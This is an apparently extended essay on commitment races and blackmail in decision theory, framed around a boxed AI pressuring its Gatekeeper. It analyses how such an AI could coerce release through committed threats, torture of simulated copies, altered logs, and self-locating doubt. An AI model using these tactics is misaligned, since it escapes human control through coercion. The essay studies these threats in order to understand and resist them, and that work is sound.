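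Which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other when it decides, not on which decides earlier in time. An AI built in ten years could therefore commit before a person alive today, if that person works out what the AI will do and adapts to it before settling his own policy. This is how a commitment race can arise in acausal blackmail, where neither side sends a message. A person who reasons carefully about a possible future AI and what it has bound itself to do puts himself in the position of the driver who sees the other driver's steering wheel fly past.

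Ignorance can therefore be an advantage. A Gatekeeper who never thinks about what the AI has committed to can't adapt to it, and if the AI knows this, it gains nothing by committing. Having information normally doesn't hurt an agent that can ignore it, but here other agents change their behaviour when they know what it will learn. Each agent has a reason to commit before thinking very hard, because it might otherwise discover something that makes it give in. But a commitment made with little thought is more likely to be bad.

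Kokotajlo considers the objection that AIs might not live in constant commitment races, since people do not seem to, but he gives several reasons to doubt it. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI might do it by changing its code. Other agents might also find an AI's commitments easier to believe. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than a person, and an AI that does not expect to live among equally powerful agents has less reason to protect its reputation.

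He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to that threat. He also once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he could not commit to it.

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) contains a similarly one-sided formal result. Two players bargain over a pie in repeated rounds. Each can commit to demanding a share between half and all of it, or stay flexible. If both demand everything, both incur a loss and the existing division continues. When the players are patient and the loss is small, there is an equilibrium in which a player who already has a large enough share can expect to get nearly the whole pie, because the other player almost always stays flexible.

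In that equilibrium, who gives way depends partly on the existing division. By analogy, a Gatekeeper might have the advantage because the box is already closed. The analogy is weak, though, because the players in the model lose little in a clash and the Gatekeeper would lose 200.

### When two commitments collide

In a game of chicken, both drivers may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Similarly, when an AI and a Gatekeeper choose their policies, the AI may bind itself to threaten everyone while the Gatekeeper binds himself to ignore threats. This is the worst outcome for both, yet each might reasonably risk it.

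Suppose each side believes the other has a 20% chance of having already committed and will adapt if it hasn't. By committing, the AI expects to gain 99 four times in five and lose 21 otherwise, for an average gain of 75. By committing to refuse, the Gatekeeper expects to lose 200 one time in five, for an average loss of 40. If he stays flexible, he expects to lose 50 because the AI will commit. So both commit, and the AI loses 21 and the Gatekeeper 200. Each was wrong about the other but reasoned correctly from what it believed.

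The AI should commit if it thinks the chance that the Gatekeeper has already bound himself is below 82.5%. The Gatekeeper should commit if he thinks the chance that the AI has already bound itself is below 25%. Both conditions could easily hold at once, leading both sides to commit and collide.

Agents that only want to defend themselves can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide, after thinking briefly about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, they go to war because they disagree about what counts as bullying.

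These standards can differ widely. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all 100, but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If each AI has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about 117, and each sees its own demand as fair and the other's as extortion.

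Computer scientists study a related setting, called a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The economist McAfee described a simple program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither would do better by submitting a different program. But it defects against a program that differs by a single character. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that most work on these games looks for stable pairs of programs and does not study what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. It also cites a result by the economist Rabin on players who talk before a game. Bargaining guarantees each player a certain minimum if they know each other's strategies exactly, but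 not under a weaker assumption. Players in a commitment race don't have exact knowledge of each other's strategies when they choose.

### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to anyone who appears committed. If someone demands $6 out of $10 from him when he thinks $5 is fair, he will refuse often enough that they earn no more on average than if they had asked for $5. Demanding the $6 earlier, or committing to the demand, would not help them. He is also suspicious of any argument that the agent that thinks less ends up with most of the money. He expects sufficiently capable agents to find a way of playing that rewards neither side for trying to outmanoeuvre the other.

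In the game of policies, this amounts to ignoring threats even from an AI that has already bound itself and can no longer change its mind. Another LessWrong commenter explained that the refusal is meant to influence the AI's earlier decision to commit. The commenter compared a committed agent to a rock with an ultimatum written on it. Refusing doesn't change what the rock does, but an agent deciding whether to turn itself into one can foresee that people will refuse it. If most such rocks used to be greedy agents, people have a reason to refuse them all.

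Kokotajlo largely agreed. An agent that reasons like Yudkowsky is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, and he expects truly rational agents to handle these cases well. He worries that people may build AIs that aren't truly rational. An expert asked today for an account of rational choice would probably offer CDT, EDT or the game theorist's best response, and an agent following any of these would give in to a credible commitment. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking early in its development, since it works well enough when there are no other agents to deal with. By the time the AI could replace it with something better, it might already have made commitments it couldn't undo.

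Wei Dai was less optimistic about the theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai could not see how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He also thought that agents might all try to win these races as cleverly as they could, or might combine racing with trade. Kokotajlo accepted that there might be no simple rule that does well among many different agents that can learn about one another and make binding commitments. A wise person with good habits might do better than any such rule.

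Yudkowsky's reply offers the Gatekeeper some reassurance if the AI is capable and expects him to ignore its threat. The reply is less reassuring if the AI carelessly committed to punishing refusal, or if it expects people to give in because most do.

### The same reasons on both sides

Yudkowsky's reply has a further difficulty. The Gatekeeper has a reason to be inflexible because the AI will then adapt to him, but the AI seems to have the same reason. It can reason that if it compromises whenever a target stands firm, targets will stand firm, so it had better commit to punishing them regardless. If both refuse to bend and expect the other to adjust, the Gatekeeper refuses the AI's demand and the AI punishes him.

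Some participants in the LessWrong discussions made this objection to Kokotajlo as well as to Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo had suggested giving an AI a firm rule against letting itself be exploited. One participant answered that such a rule works against opponents who adapt to it, but that the whole problem is that opponents may not. Another pointed out that if the Gatekeeper punishes unfair demands, the AI can in turn punish people whose idea of fairness is too far from its own, which gives them a reason to change it. Neither side can settle the matter by appealing to fairness, because they disagree about what is fair.

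Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, because exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, but it can still suffer a great deal. So a consequentialist should adopt such a rule only if it expects to meet few agents that will harm it regardless. This is the condition e·h < r·d again, and the symmetry objection is a doubt about whether e will stay small. If threateners reason as refusers do, some of them will have committed to punishing refusers whatever they learn, and e will rise.

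Economists have found that commitment can help the person who receives a proposal as well as the person who makes it. In the model of *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), which concerns offers rather than threats, a responder may gain by committing to reject some policies that would benefit her, because this steers the proposer towards policies she likes even more. In some cases, she gets close to nothing if she can't commit.

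In the running example, however, the AI has a stronger reason to commit than the Gatekeeper, because the two stand to gain and lose different amounts. The AI needs only a 17.5% chance of prevailing to justify binding itself, while the Gatekeeper needs 75%, so the AI is more likely to commit. In Mechanical Blackmail, both sides need a chance of about 99.9%.

If the AI knows that the Gatekeeper considers its release worse than any punishment, it cannot gain by committing to punish him for refusing, because he will refuse anyway. A reset that prevents the punishment also helps the Gatekeeper, because he then has nothing to fear from refusing an AI that has made this commitment.

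A participant who pressed the symmetry objection thought such asymmetries would make commitments to harm every refuser rare overall. An agent would probably want to make one only if it had extreme values and little to lose. That seems plausible for people and governments, but a boxed AI facing deletion might fit the description well.

### Why check whether the commitment is real?

The AI's commitment only works on a Gatekeeper who believes in it, and he might do better not to find out whether it is real. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI has committed to threatening everyone, and that otherwise it threatens selectively. If he ignores it without checking, he loses 40 on average. If he checks and yields only when the commitment is real, he loses 10 on average, so checking seems to be worth 30 to him.

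But this assumes that the AI would behave the same way whether or not the Gatekeeper checked. If it knows that he will check and then adapt, it has a reason to bind itself, and he will lose 50. If it knows that he won't check, binding itself gains it nothing, so it may as well be selective, and he loses nothing. He therefore has a reason to refuse even a free and perfectly reliable proof that the AI will punish him.

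A commenter on Kokotajlo's post raised this point using the game of chicken. A driver who wears a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The commenter added that a blindfolded driver could carry a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, and so avoid some crashes without seeing any commitments. In acausal cases, an agent can put on a blindfold by declining to simulate the other agent.

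Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is a kind of commitment, because the driver has decided to act on what he already believes. The commitment works only if the other driver sees the blindfold in time. A driver with a scanner may lose to one who wears only a blindfold, because he can adapt to what the scanner shows him. On this view, the drivers might race to stop looking, and could still crash if each wrongly expected the other to swerve.

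The blindfold also fails if the Gatekeeper is already suspicious enough. If he starts out 30% sure that the AI is committed and his threshold is 25%, the AI doesn't have to prove anything. He would then want evidence that the AI is *not* committed, which an AI that had bound itself couldn't supply.

The opposite problem is that a target who wants to check the AI's commitment may be unable to. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that even agents that can read each other's source code may be unable to inspect all of it, and that the code's owner may change it afterwards. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a related problem with contracts. In its model, one party, such as a company issuing debt, knows how much it would lose by breaking its word, and the other party does not. The power to commit is then of no use to the party that has it. If this result applied to blackmail,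 it would favour targets who cannot see what the AI has bound itself to, but the model deals with contracts that both sides enter willingly.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider commitments that others can verify after the event. With a threat of this kind, the Gatekeeper would have to answer before he could learn whether the AI meant it.

An agent might find it hard to remain ignorant of how its opponent thinks. One LessWrong participant first argued that an agent can easily avoid simulating an opponent, because doing so would require simulating the whole history that produced it. He later became less certain, because even a rough guess about how an opponent thinks may influence what an agent does. A Gatekeeper who has read about commitment races has already made such a guess.

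### Delaying a commitment

A proposal called Boomerang tries to prevent collisions by letting agents withdraw each commitment during a fixed delay before it becomes binding. Agents register their commitments with a shared registry, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each one. An agent may make its final decision depend on the decisions of agents whose commitments become binding earlier, but not normally on those of agents whose commitments become binding later.

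The proposal illustrates this with a game of chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who swerves loses 20, and one who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. Bob doesn't notice, so he makes the same commitment a second later. Normally they would crash. Under Boomerang, Bob can still decide to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She can't make her decision depend on his, so she keeps her commitment and he swerves.

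Each driver submits their final decision on whether to withdraw in encrypted form and reveals it only after the delay. Otherwise the drivers would race to announce that they had decided not to withdraw. Anyone who learns of a decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages leaks.

A further rule allows bargaining. Bob can propose that both drivers stop and that he publicly praise Alice's courage and pay her 1. He would lose 1 instead of 20, and she would gain 11 instead of 10. Alice may make her decision depend on his new commitment, even though it becomes binding after hers.

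Boomerang could prevent some disasters between agents that sincerely want to avoid them, but it would do less against blackmail. If the AI registers its plan to punish all refusers one second before the Gatekeeper registers his plan to refuse, under the rules he has reason to back down. He loses 50 instead of 200, and the AI gets out. If he registers first, the AI should back down. The protocol settles who has won the race, but the agents still race to register, and registering early becomes less risky because they can withdraw.

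The proposal also depends on everybody using it. An agent that can bind itself some other way has no reason to wait, which is described in the proposal as probably its hardest problem. An agent might defeat the secrecy by stating its decision publicly and paying a reliable intermediary to submit it. It might also refuse to back down when it was second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A boxed AI that wanted to blackmail its Gatekeeper would have little reason to join a system designed to give the Gatekeeper time to think.

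### Leaving room to change one's mind

An agent can also commit itself conditionally, for instance to refuse all threats except those of a certain kind. Conditional commitments can achieve things that unconditional ones can't. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), no commitment by one player alone leads both to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They can reach stable cooperation if each commits to cooperating on condition that the other does. But each player's commitment then refers to the other's, which may refer back to the first, and the number of possible commitments can be infinite.

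Some commenters on Kokotajlo's post thought that making the commitment conditional would remove most of the danger. An agent could commit to punishing unfair demands "unless I learn of a good reason not to", and so avoid locking in a mistake. Kokotajlo replied that the agent would still have to decide which exceptions to allow. While deciding, it might realise that a certain kind of blackmailer will threaten it regardless, and make an exception for that blackmailer, which would mean giving in to it in advance.

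Another participant saw a problem with making an exception for blackmailers that could not have known about it. If many people make that exception, any agent can win by committing to punish every refusal, provided it hasn't worked out why this wins. The exception looks safer because it gives nobody a reason to become such a blackmailer, but it rewards thoughtless commitments, which are the ones that cause collisions.

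"Open-minded updatelessness" is a more careful version of the same idea. An ordinary updateless agent keeps to its original policy even if it later becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered. An open-minded agent switches to the policy that would have looked best if it had known of those possibilities from the start. This seems a sensible protection against foolish early commitments. For example, an agent that had never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution might treat a demand based on it as bullying, but could stop doing so after learning about the solution.

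An AI can still try to exploit the Gatekeeper's willingness to revise his policy by presenting its commitment to punish refusals as a possibility he had not considered. He needs some way to tell an insight from pressure, and being open-minded or having a list of exceptions does not give him one.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could instead study bargaining in general and adopt a strategy with good properties before doing the dangerous work of figuring out what hostile agents might commit to. A laboratory could ask the same of a Gatekeeper, who can decide how to respond to threats without knowing their details. But putting off that work is safe only if nobody takes advantage of the delay.

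### Why updateless choice does not settle the race

Updateless agents refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail because the researcher studies their policy and adapts to it. In other cases they can still give in to blackmail, and two updateless agents can end up fighting, because each chooses the policy that looks best according to its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything. In the running example, the Gatekeeper's best policy is to yield if its prior chance that an AI has bound itself to threaten everyone is above 25% and it treats that chance as fixed. An AI's best policy is to threaten everyone if, under its prior, more than 17.5% of Gatekeepers will adapt and the rest will ignore it.

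Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that agents face a general trade-off. An agent that responds to what the other side does can avoid a collision, but this gives the other side power over it. Committing to an action regardless of what the other side does preserves the agent's bargaining power but risks a collision. An updateless agent balances the two according to its prior. Agents with different priors will strike different balances, so they may still collide even if they all reason in the same way.

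Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents should never need to avoid information, because they respond to what they learn as their past selves would have wanted. The exception is when some perverse agent punishes them for knowing things, even though doing so harms the punisher. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but said it must decide in advance which facts may change its behaviour. He sees no rule for deciding this that works whatever the agent believes.

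Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem by itself. A superintelligence should easily beat a person at the board game Go, but beating a copy of itself stays hard because the copy improves as it does. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against the copy. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but they can also find better ways to get a slightly larger share, so one would need a further argument to show that cooperation improves faster.

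One commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on anything it works out by thinking but stays updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, though the commenter accepted that it would lose out in some unusual problems. Soto's main reply was that other agents might not adopt the same compromise. If some of them still expect to gain by exploiting agents that think things through, an agent that reasons carefully about its opponents would be an easy target.

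Soto expects most thinking to be safe in practice because of the habits and values that real agents are likely to have. He claims that this safety depends on facts about those agents, and that adopting the right decision theory does not guarantee it. For the Gatekeeper, the relevant fact is whether the AI formed its policy by asking what he would do or settled it before considering him.

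## Telling a threat from a warning or an offer

A Gatekeeper who ignores threats has to decide which proposals count as threats. If he ignores too many proposals, he loses trades that would have helped him, but if he ignores too few, an AI can get what it wants by describing its threats as something else.

He may not be able to tell a threat from an offer by the payoffs in front of him. Take again the AI that is torturing copies of people and offers to stop, and suppose that he counts the torture as a loss of 200 and the concession it wants as a loss of 50. Once the torture is under way, he must choose between losing 50 and losing 200, whatever the AI's reason for starting. If it tortures because it likes to, he should agree. If it started only to get the concession in exchange for stopping, and can predict his answer, a policy of refusing would have kept it from starting.

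In his LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Vladimir Nesov describes how people compare a proposal with a "default" in which the other side does nothing in particular. Blackmail leaves the target worse off than the default whichever option they choose, while a trade leaves them better off if they accept. But by the time the target has to choose, the other side has already made its proposal and the default can no longer happen. Without some reason to still compare the proposal with the default, leaving someone's car intact would look like a gift.

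Nesov concludes that most of the difficulty in applying the advice to refuse blackmail lies in first telling blackmail from trade, which the advice leaves to intuition. He suspects that "blackmail" may only be a name for the feeling that one should refuse. If he is right, the advice means little more than "refuse what you should refuse", and a Gatekeeper needs some other test.

### Who loses if the harm happens

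Parfit (1984) distinguishes threats from warnings by who would lose. Suppose someone says he will do X unless you do Y. This is a warning if X would be worse for you but not for him, and a threat if X would be worse for both of you.

Parfit's definition suits the argument for ignoring threats, which assumes that punishing a refusal leaves the threatener worse off. But it classes some obvious blackmail as a warning. An AI with computing power to spare might lose nothing by torturing copies, even if its only reason for doing so was to get a concession. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a crazy person who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone. He would be happy to blow up your car, so by Parfit's definition he is only warning you, but the commenter thinks he is plainly blackmailing you.

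Parfit's definition also covers a good deal of bargaining. His own example is a person who refuses to cooperate unless he gets the largest share of the benefits. This counts as a threat because everyone, including him, loses if he stops cooperating, and most people would probably call it one. But the definition would cover a café that charges $3.95 for a coffee that costs $1 to make and turns away a customer who offers $3. The café gives up a $2 profit and the customer goes without coffee, so both are worse off than if it had accepted. Someone who refused to give in to anything the definition covers would therefore struggle to make ordinary purchases.

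### What would normally have happened

Most later work on coercion follows the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay *Coercion* compares a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If refusing would leave the target worse off than that, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise, it is an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the wording doesn't settle which it is, because a robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". The robber is making a threat because the victim would normally have kept both, while the company is making an offer because the customer would not normally have had the medicine.

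*Coercive Offers* gives a more formal version of the comparison, from the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Let *a* be how well the target does by complying, *b* how well he does by refusing, and *n* how well he would have done if nobody had made the proposal. Steiner's conditions are:

- Threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- Offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- "Throffer", a mixture of the two: *a* > *n* > *b*

If a Gatekeeper's payoff is 0 without the proposal (*n*), −50 if he complies (*a*) and −200 if he refuses (*b*), he faces a threat. An AI that promises him a cure if he complies and torture if he refuses is making a throffer. *Coercive Offers* objects that a target may also prefer to refuse an offer, so that *b* is greater than *a*. That seems easy to fix by comparing only *b* with *n*, but finding *n* is much harder.

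Nozick showed why with the case of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day, the owner says he will not beat the slave tomorrow if, and only if, the slave performs some task. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer, but it sounds like a threat. Nozick therefore added a second comparison, with what morality requires. Kiener, in the encyclopedia article *Coercion* (also the title of Nozick's essay), calls these the statistical and moral baselines. When the two give different results, Nozick uses the one the target prefers. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, under which he is not beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

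The same rule can favour the statistical baseline. A drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now demands that the addict also do a disagreeable task. We may suppose that the supplier morally should not sell the drug at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that is the baseline, and the new demand is a threat compared with it.

Both baselines have problems. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a seller who raises his price leaves his customers worse off than normal, and so would count as threatening them. The moral baseline requires people to agree on what they owe each other. A commenter on Nesov's post observed that when firefighters go on strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public. The moral baseline can also miss everyday blackmail. In Kiener's example,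 someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, so it would not leave the criminal worse off than he is entitled to be.

Philosophers of coercion mostly want to know whether a person's consent was valid, or whether he deserves blame for what he did under pressure, but a Gatekeeper wants to know whether a policy of refusing would prevent the harm. If the slave owner beats his slave for no reason, refusing the task will not prevent any beatings. The owner may be coercing the slave, as the moral baseline implies, but telling the slave to ignore him would be bad advice.

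Zimmerman tries to explain coercion without a moral baseline. He imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island, and the next day offers him a terrible job there. The owner of the island's only other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad one. Zimmerman thinks both owners make genuine offers and both exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevents him from being somewhere better. Similarly, he distinguishes a person who throws someone into the water and then sells him a rescue from a passer-by who sells him one. This distinction comes closer to what the Gatekeeper needs, because refusing to deal with kidnappers might discourage kidnapping, while refusing to deal with passers-by does not keep anyone from falling into the water.

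### Whether the harm depends on the target's response

A commenter on Nesov's post suggested asking what the other side would do if it did not think the target could respond to incentives. The other side is making a threat if it plans the harm only because the target might respond, but not if it would plan the harm anyway.

The commenter applied this test to someone who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. The demand is blackmail if it comes from a decent person, who would have saved the child anyway, and a trade if it comes from an agent that cares only about making paperclips, which would have let the child drown. The test fits the argument for ignoring threats better than the others do, because an agent that plans a harm only to influence the target may drop the plan if it predicts that the target will refuse.

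The same commenter noted that an agent could get around the test by making itself sadistic, like the AI that learns to enjoy torture so that it can use it in bargaining. Another participant described a simpler trick. The blackmailer says that he has discovered someone else's plan to hurt the target, and that he can prevent it but doing so is expensive. The test gives the right answer if the target knows that the blackmailer invented or arranged the plan, but the target may have no way to find out.

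It is also unclear what we should assume a target who cannot respond to incentives would do. Suppose a police officer tells a man to drop his gun or be shot. The officer may shoot him in self-defence if he will keep the gun whatever anyone says, but won't if he will drop it regardless. We could get a single answer by assuming that the target is certain to refuse. The officer is then giving a warning, which seems right. But an AI that has bound itself to punish every refusal would also harm a target who was certain to refuse, so its threat would count as a warning too. To classify the threat correctly, we have to ask whether the AI would have made that commitment if nobody could respond to incentives.

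### Hard bargaining

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI could protect itself from blackmail by visibly rewriting its goals so that it strongly disliked giving in, like the proud agent that Schwarz proposed. To do this, it would have to specify what blackmail is, which means distinguishing threats from warnings and offers.

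Miller and colleagues give the example of two players who have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. A player who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but it is hard to say exactly how he differs from a player who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. The AI would also want to remain free to bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

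One test is to ask what each person would do if the other side could not respond to incentives. It shows that the barista is not making a threat, because the barista would still not give free coffee to somebody who was never going to pay. But the test does not distinguish a player who insists on $80 from one who insists on $50. If the other player were fixed on leaving them $20, either player, caring only about money, would take it. Both hold out for more only because the other player might give way. Anyone who ignored all such pressure would therefore treat fair bargainers as blackmailers. To tell them apart, he would need a standard of fairness, and people may disagree about that too.

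Deterrence raises the same difficulty. One commenter on Nesov's post proposed a definition of blackmail based on each side's payoffs, then noticed that it included punishing criminals. A Gatekeeper who promises to reset any AI that threatens him may also be making a threat, if resetting the AI leaves him worse off and he would not do it to an AI that could not respond to the promise. In that case, an AI that ignored threats would ignore his promise too.

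Nesov later guessed that a person is being blackmailed when he wishes the situation were not happening and the right response is the one that makes it as unlikely as possible. Another participant objected that this definition also fits a nuclear blackmailer, who commits himself to a disastrous response so that his victim is less likely to refuse. Even if the definition could exclude the blackmailer, the target would need to know the right response before he could tell whether he was being blackmailed.

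### Four statements from a boxed AI

Suppose that a boxed AI wants a faster connection, which would cost the Gatekeeper 50. It might make any of these statements:

1. It knows how to cure a disease, and will keep the cure to itself unless he agrees.
2. A rival laboratory's AI will soon do great harm, and it will help to prevent this only if he agrees.
3. It will torture copies of him unless he agrees.
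4. It has been torturing copies of him since last week, and will stop if he agrees.

The tests give these results:

| Statement | Would the harm also be worse for the AI? | Is refusing worse than the normal course of events? | Would the AI plan the same thing if he could not respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a cure | Threat if the AI would gain by sharing it, otherwise a warning | Offer, unless the AI normally shares its discoveries | Threat if it would have shared the cure, otherwise an offer |
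| Danger from a rival's AI | Threat if the AI would suffer too, otherwise a warning | Offer | Offer, unless it arranged the danger or would have helped for nothing |
| Torturing copies | Threat if torture costs it anything, otherwise a warning | Threat | Threat, unless it would torture them anyway |
| Stopping a torture already begun | Threat if continuing costs it anything, otherwise a warning | Offer by the statistical baseline, threat by the moral one | Threat if it began the torture to sell the end of it, otherwise an offer |

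An AI that has given its discoveries away for months may suddenly start charging because it has stopped caring about patients, or because research takes more computing power than it expected. Its new price is then no more a threat than a shop's price is, even though the statistical baseline, which is what the AI has usually done, would make it look like blackmail.

If the rival's AI is a real danger, the statement contains useful information. The Gatekeeper can act on it without granting the request, for instance by telephoning the other laboratory. If the rival's AI would also destroy the boxed AI, the boxed AI has its own reason to help. It would then be withholding help it would otherwise have given for nothing, like the decent person at the pond.

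The plan to torture copies is blackmail by almost any test, as long as the AI has no other reason to do it. If the AI has already begun the torture and offers to stop, the Gatekeeper is in the position of Nozick's slave. If it began the torture to get something in return for stopping, the offer is blackmail, and a known policy of refusing would have prevented the torture. If it began for reasons unrelated to him or anyone else who might give it something to stop, then stopping in return for a faster connection is a fair trade, however repellent those reasons, because both sides are better off.

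Whether the AI's proposal is a threat or an offer matters most when the AI asks for something the target could reasonably give. If it asks to be released, and the target considers that worse than anything else at stake, he should refuse either way.

### What a Gatekeeper can observe

The AI's motive decides the last case, and often the others, but the Gatekeeper may see the same behaviour whatever the motive. In Zimmerman's human example, one prosecutor charges a man with heroin trafficking because the case is strong, and only later thinks of offering him a lesser charge in return for evidence. Another prosecutor has a weak case but brings the same charge to frighten the man into accepting the same bargain. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive. Only the first would have brought the charge without a bargain in mind, but nobody could know this without knowing what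 each intended.

The Gatekeeper can still act on probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that an AI offering to stop torturing copies would have tortured them regardless of his policy. Suppose the other AIs predict him correctly and start torturing only if he would give in. Then *p* replaces e in the condition e·h < r·d, and refusing is the better policy when *p* is below 25%.

The Gatekeeper can also look at where the harm comes from. According to a commenter on Nesov's post, giving in to a blackmailer encourages people to dig up dirt on you or kidnap your family, while trading encourages them to acquire goods you might want. The Gatekeeper can therefore ask what an AI would do more of if it knew he would agree. If it offers to cure a disease, he can confirm from medical records that the disease existed before the AI did. Agreeing to the trade may encourage the AI to look for other cures, though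 it may also encourage it to hold back results it would have shared. If it threatens torture, it can produce as much as its computing power allows, and each concession gives it a reason to produce more.

The machine's logs might show when the torture began. If it began long before the AI had any prospect of being paid to stop, that is some evidence that the AI was not planning to bargain. But an AI that foresaw its confinement could have started early for just that reason, and it might be able to alter the logs. In most cases, the Gatekeeper would probably do best to refuse to pay the AI to stop any harm that it could have started itself. He will sometimes be wrong about its motive, and the AI will then go on torturing copies that he could have saved for 50.

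## Threats backed by simulated copies or by an AI that does not yet exist

So far, the Gatekeeper has known that he is outside the box and has only had to decide how much the copies matter to him. Armstrong's AI tries to make its Gatekeeper, Dave, doubt that he is outside. The more copies it makes, the less sure he can be that he is the original.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, describes a similar threat, but one made by the heroes. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has built a replica of his battlestation and put a duplicate of him inside, called Dup, who has exactly the same experiences and is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well.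 Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

The Force cannot reach Dr. Evil, and he doesn't care what happens to Dup. Elga still concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he cannot tell which of the two he is. He remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, but so does Dup. Elga compares Dr. Evil to a man in the trunk of a car who knows that he will wake twice in the night, at one and at two, and will have forgotten the first awakening by the second. When the man wakes, he remembers no earlier awakening, but that gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock.

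Under Elga's general rule, Indifference, someone who knows that several people in the world are in a state indistinguishable from his own should think himself equally likely to be any of them. Dr. Evil should therefore put the chance that he is Dup at 50%.

To defend the even split, Elga imagines researchers who duplicate a sleeping man named Al and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, he should think heads 10% likely, and learning that he is Al should not change this. Elga then supposes Al learns instead that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga thinks Al should still consider heads 10% likely.

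If both pieces of news leave the chance of heads at 10%, then "tails, and I am Al" must be as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". They split the 90% chance of tails equally, so each has a 45% chance. "Heads, and I am Al" is a ninth as likely as either, at 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads, and I am the duplicate". The chance that he is Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

The claim about the odder news is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variation in which the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Elga says that whoever wakes should not cry "I made it!", because somebody with those memories was going to wake whichever way the coin fell. But if Al had started out 90% confident that he was Al, the odder news would have raised his confidence in heads from 10% to 50%. It leaves that confidence at 10% only if he already thought he was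 equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, so a critic can fairly say that Elga assumes what he wants to prove.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to the principle itself, arguing that principles of this kind usually confuse uncertainty with risk and that they lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical situations. However, a threatener doesn't need an exact 50%. A Gatekeeper who would lose 50 by yielding and 200 by refusing if he is a copy has reason to yield once he puts the chance of being a copy above 20%.

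### A million copies

If Dave knows the AI is running a million copies in exactly his state, then under Indifference, the chance that he is the original is about one in a million. Suppose he cares only about himself and what his own act will cause. If he is a copy, he loses 200 by refusing and nothing by yielding. If he is the original, he loses 50 by yielding.

With N copies, he should yield whenever 200N is greater than 50, so a single copy is enough. A Gatekeeper who counts the AI's release as a loss of 1,000 could previously ignore a punishment of 200 under every decision theory, but six copies are enough to outweigh that loss. With a million copies, he should refuse only if he counts release as a loss of more than 200 million.

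Dave would rarely know that the copies exist, though, and Indifference does not cover cases where he is unsure. It applies only to people within one possible world, and Elga says it would be absurd to extend it to every imaginable person with the same experiences. Suppose Dave thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has made a million copies of him. If hearing the threat does not change that figure, he is just under 1% likely to be a copy, and should refuse. But some philosophers would give more weight to worlds that contain more people in his position. On that view, he is about 99.99% likely to be a copy, and seems bound to yield. An AI with a weak claim to have made copies benefits greatly if Dave reasons in the second way.

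Armstrong's supposition that the AI is trustworthy does not remove the doubt. Each copy hears a simulated AI promise to create several million copies of him. That promise is false for almost everyone who hears it unless the simulated AI keeps it, and the AIs inside its simulations keep theirs, without end. The Philosophy Defense Force worded its message better, because the message is true whoever reads it.

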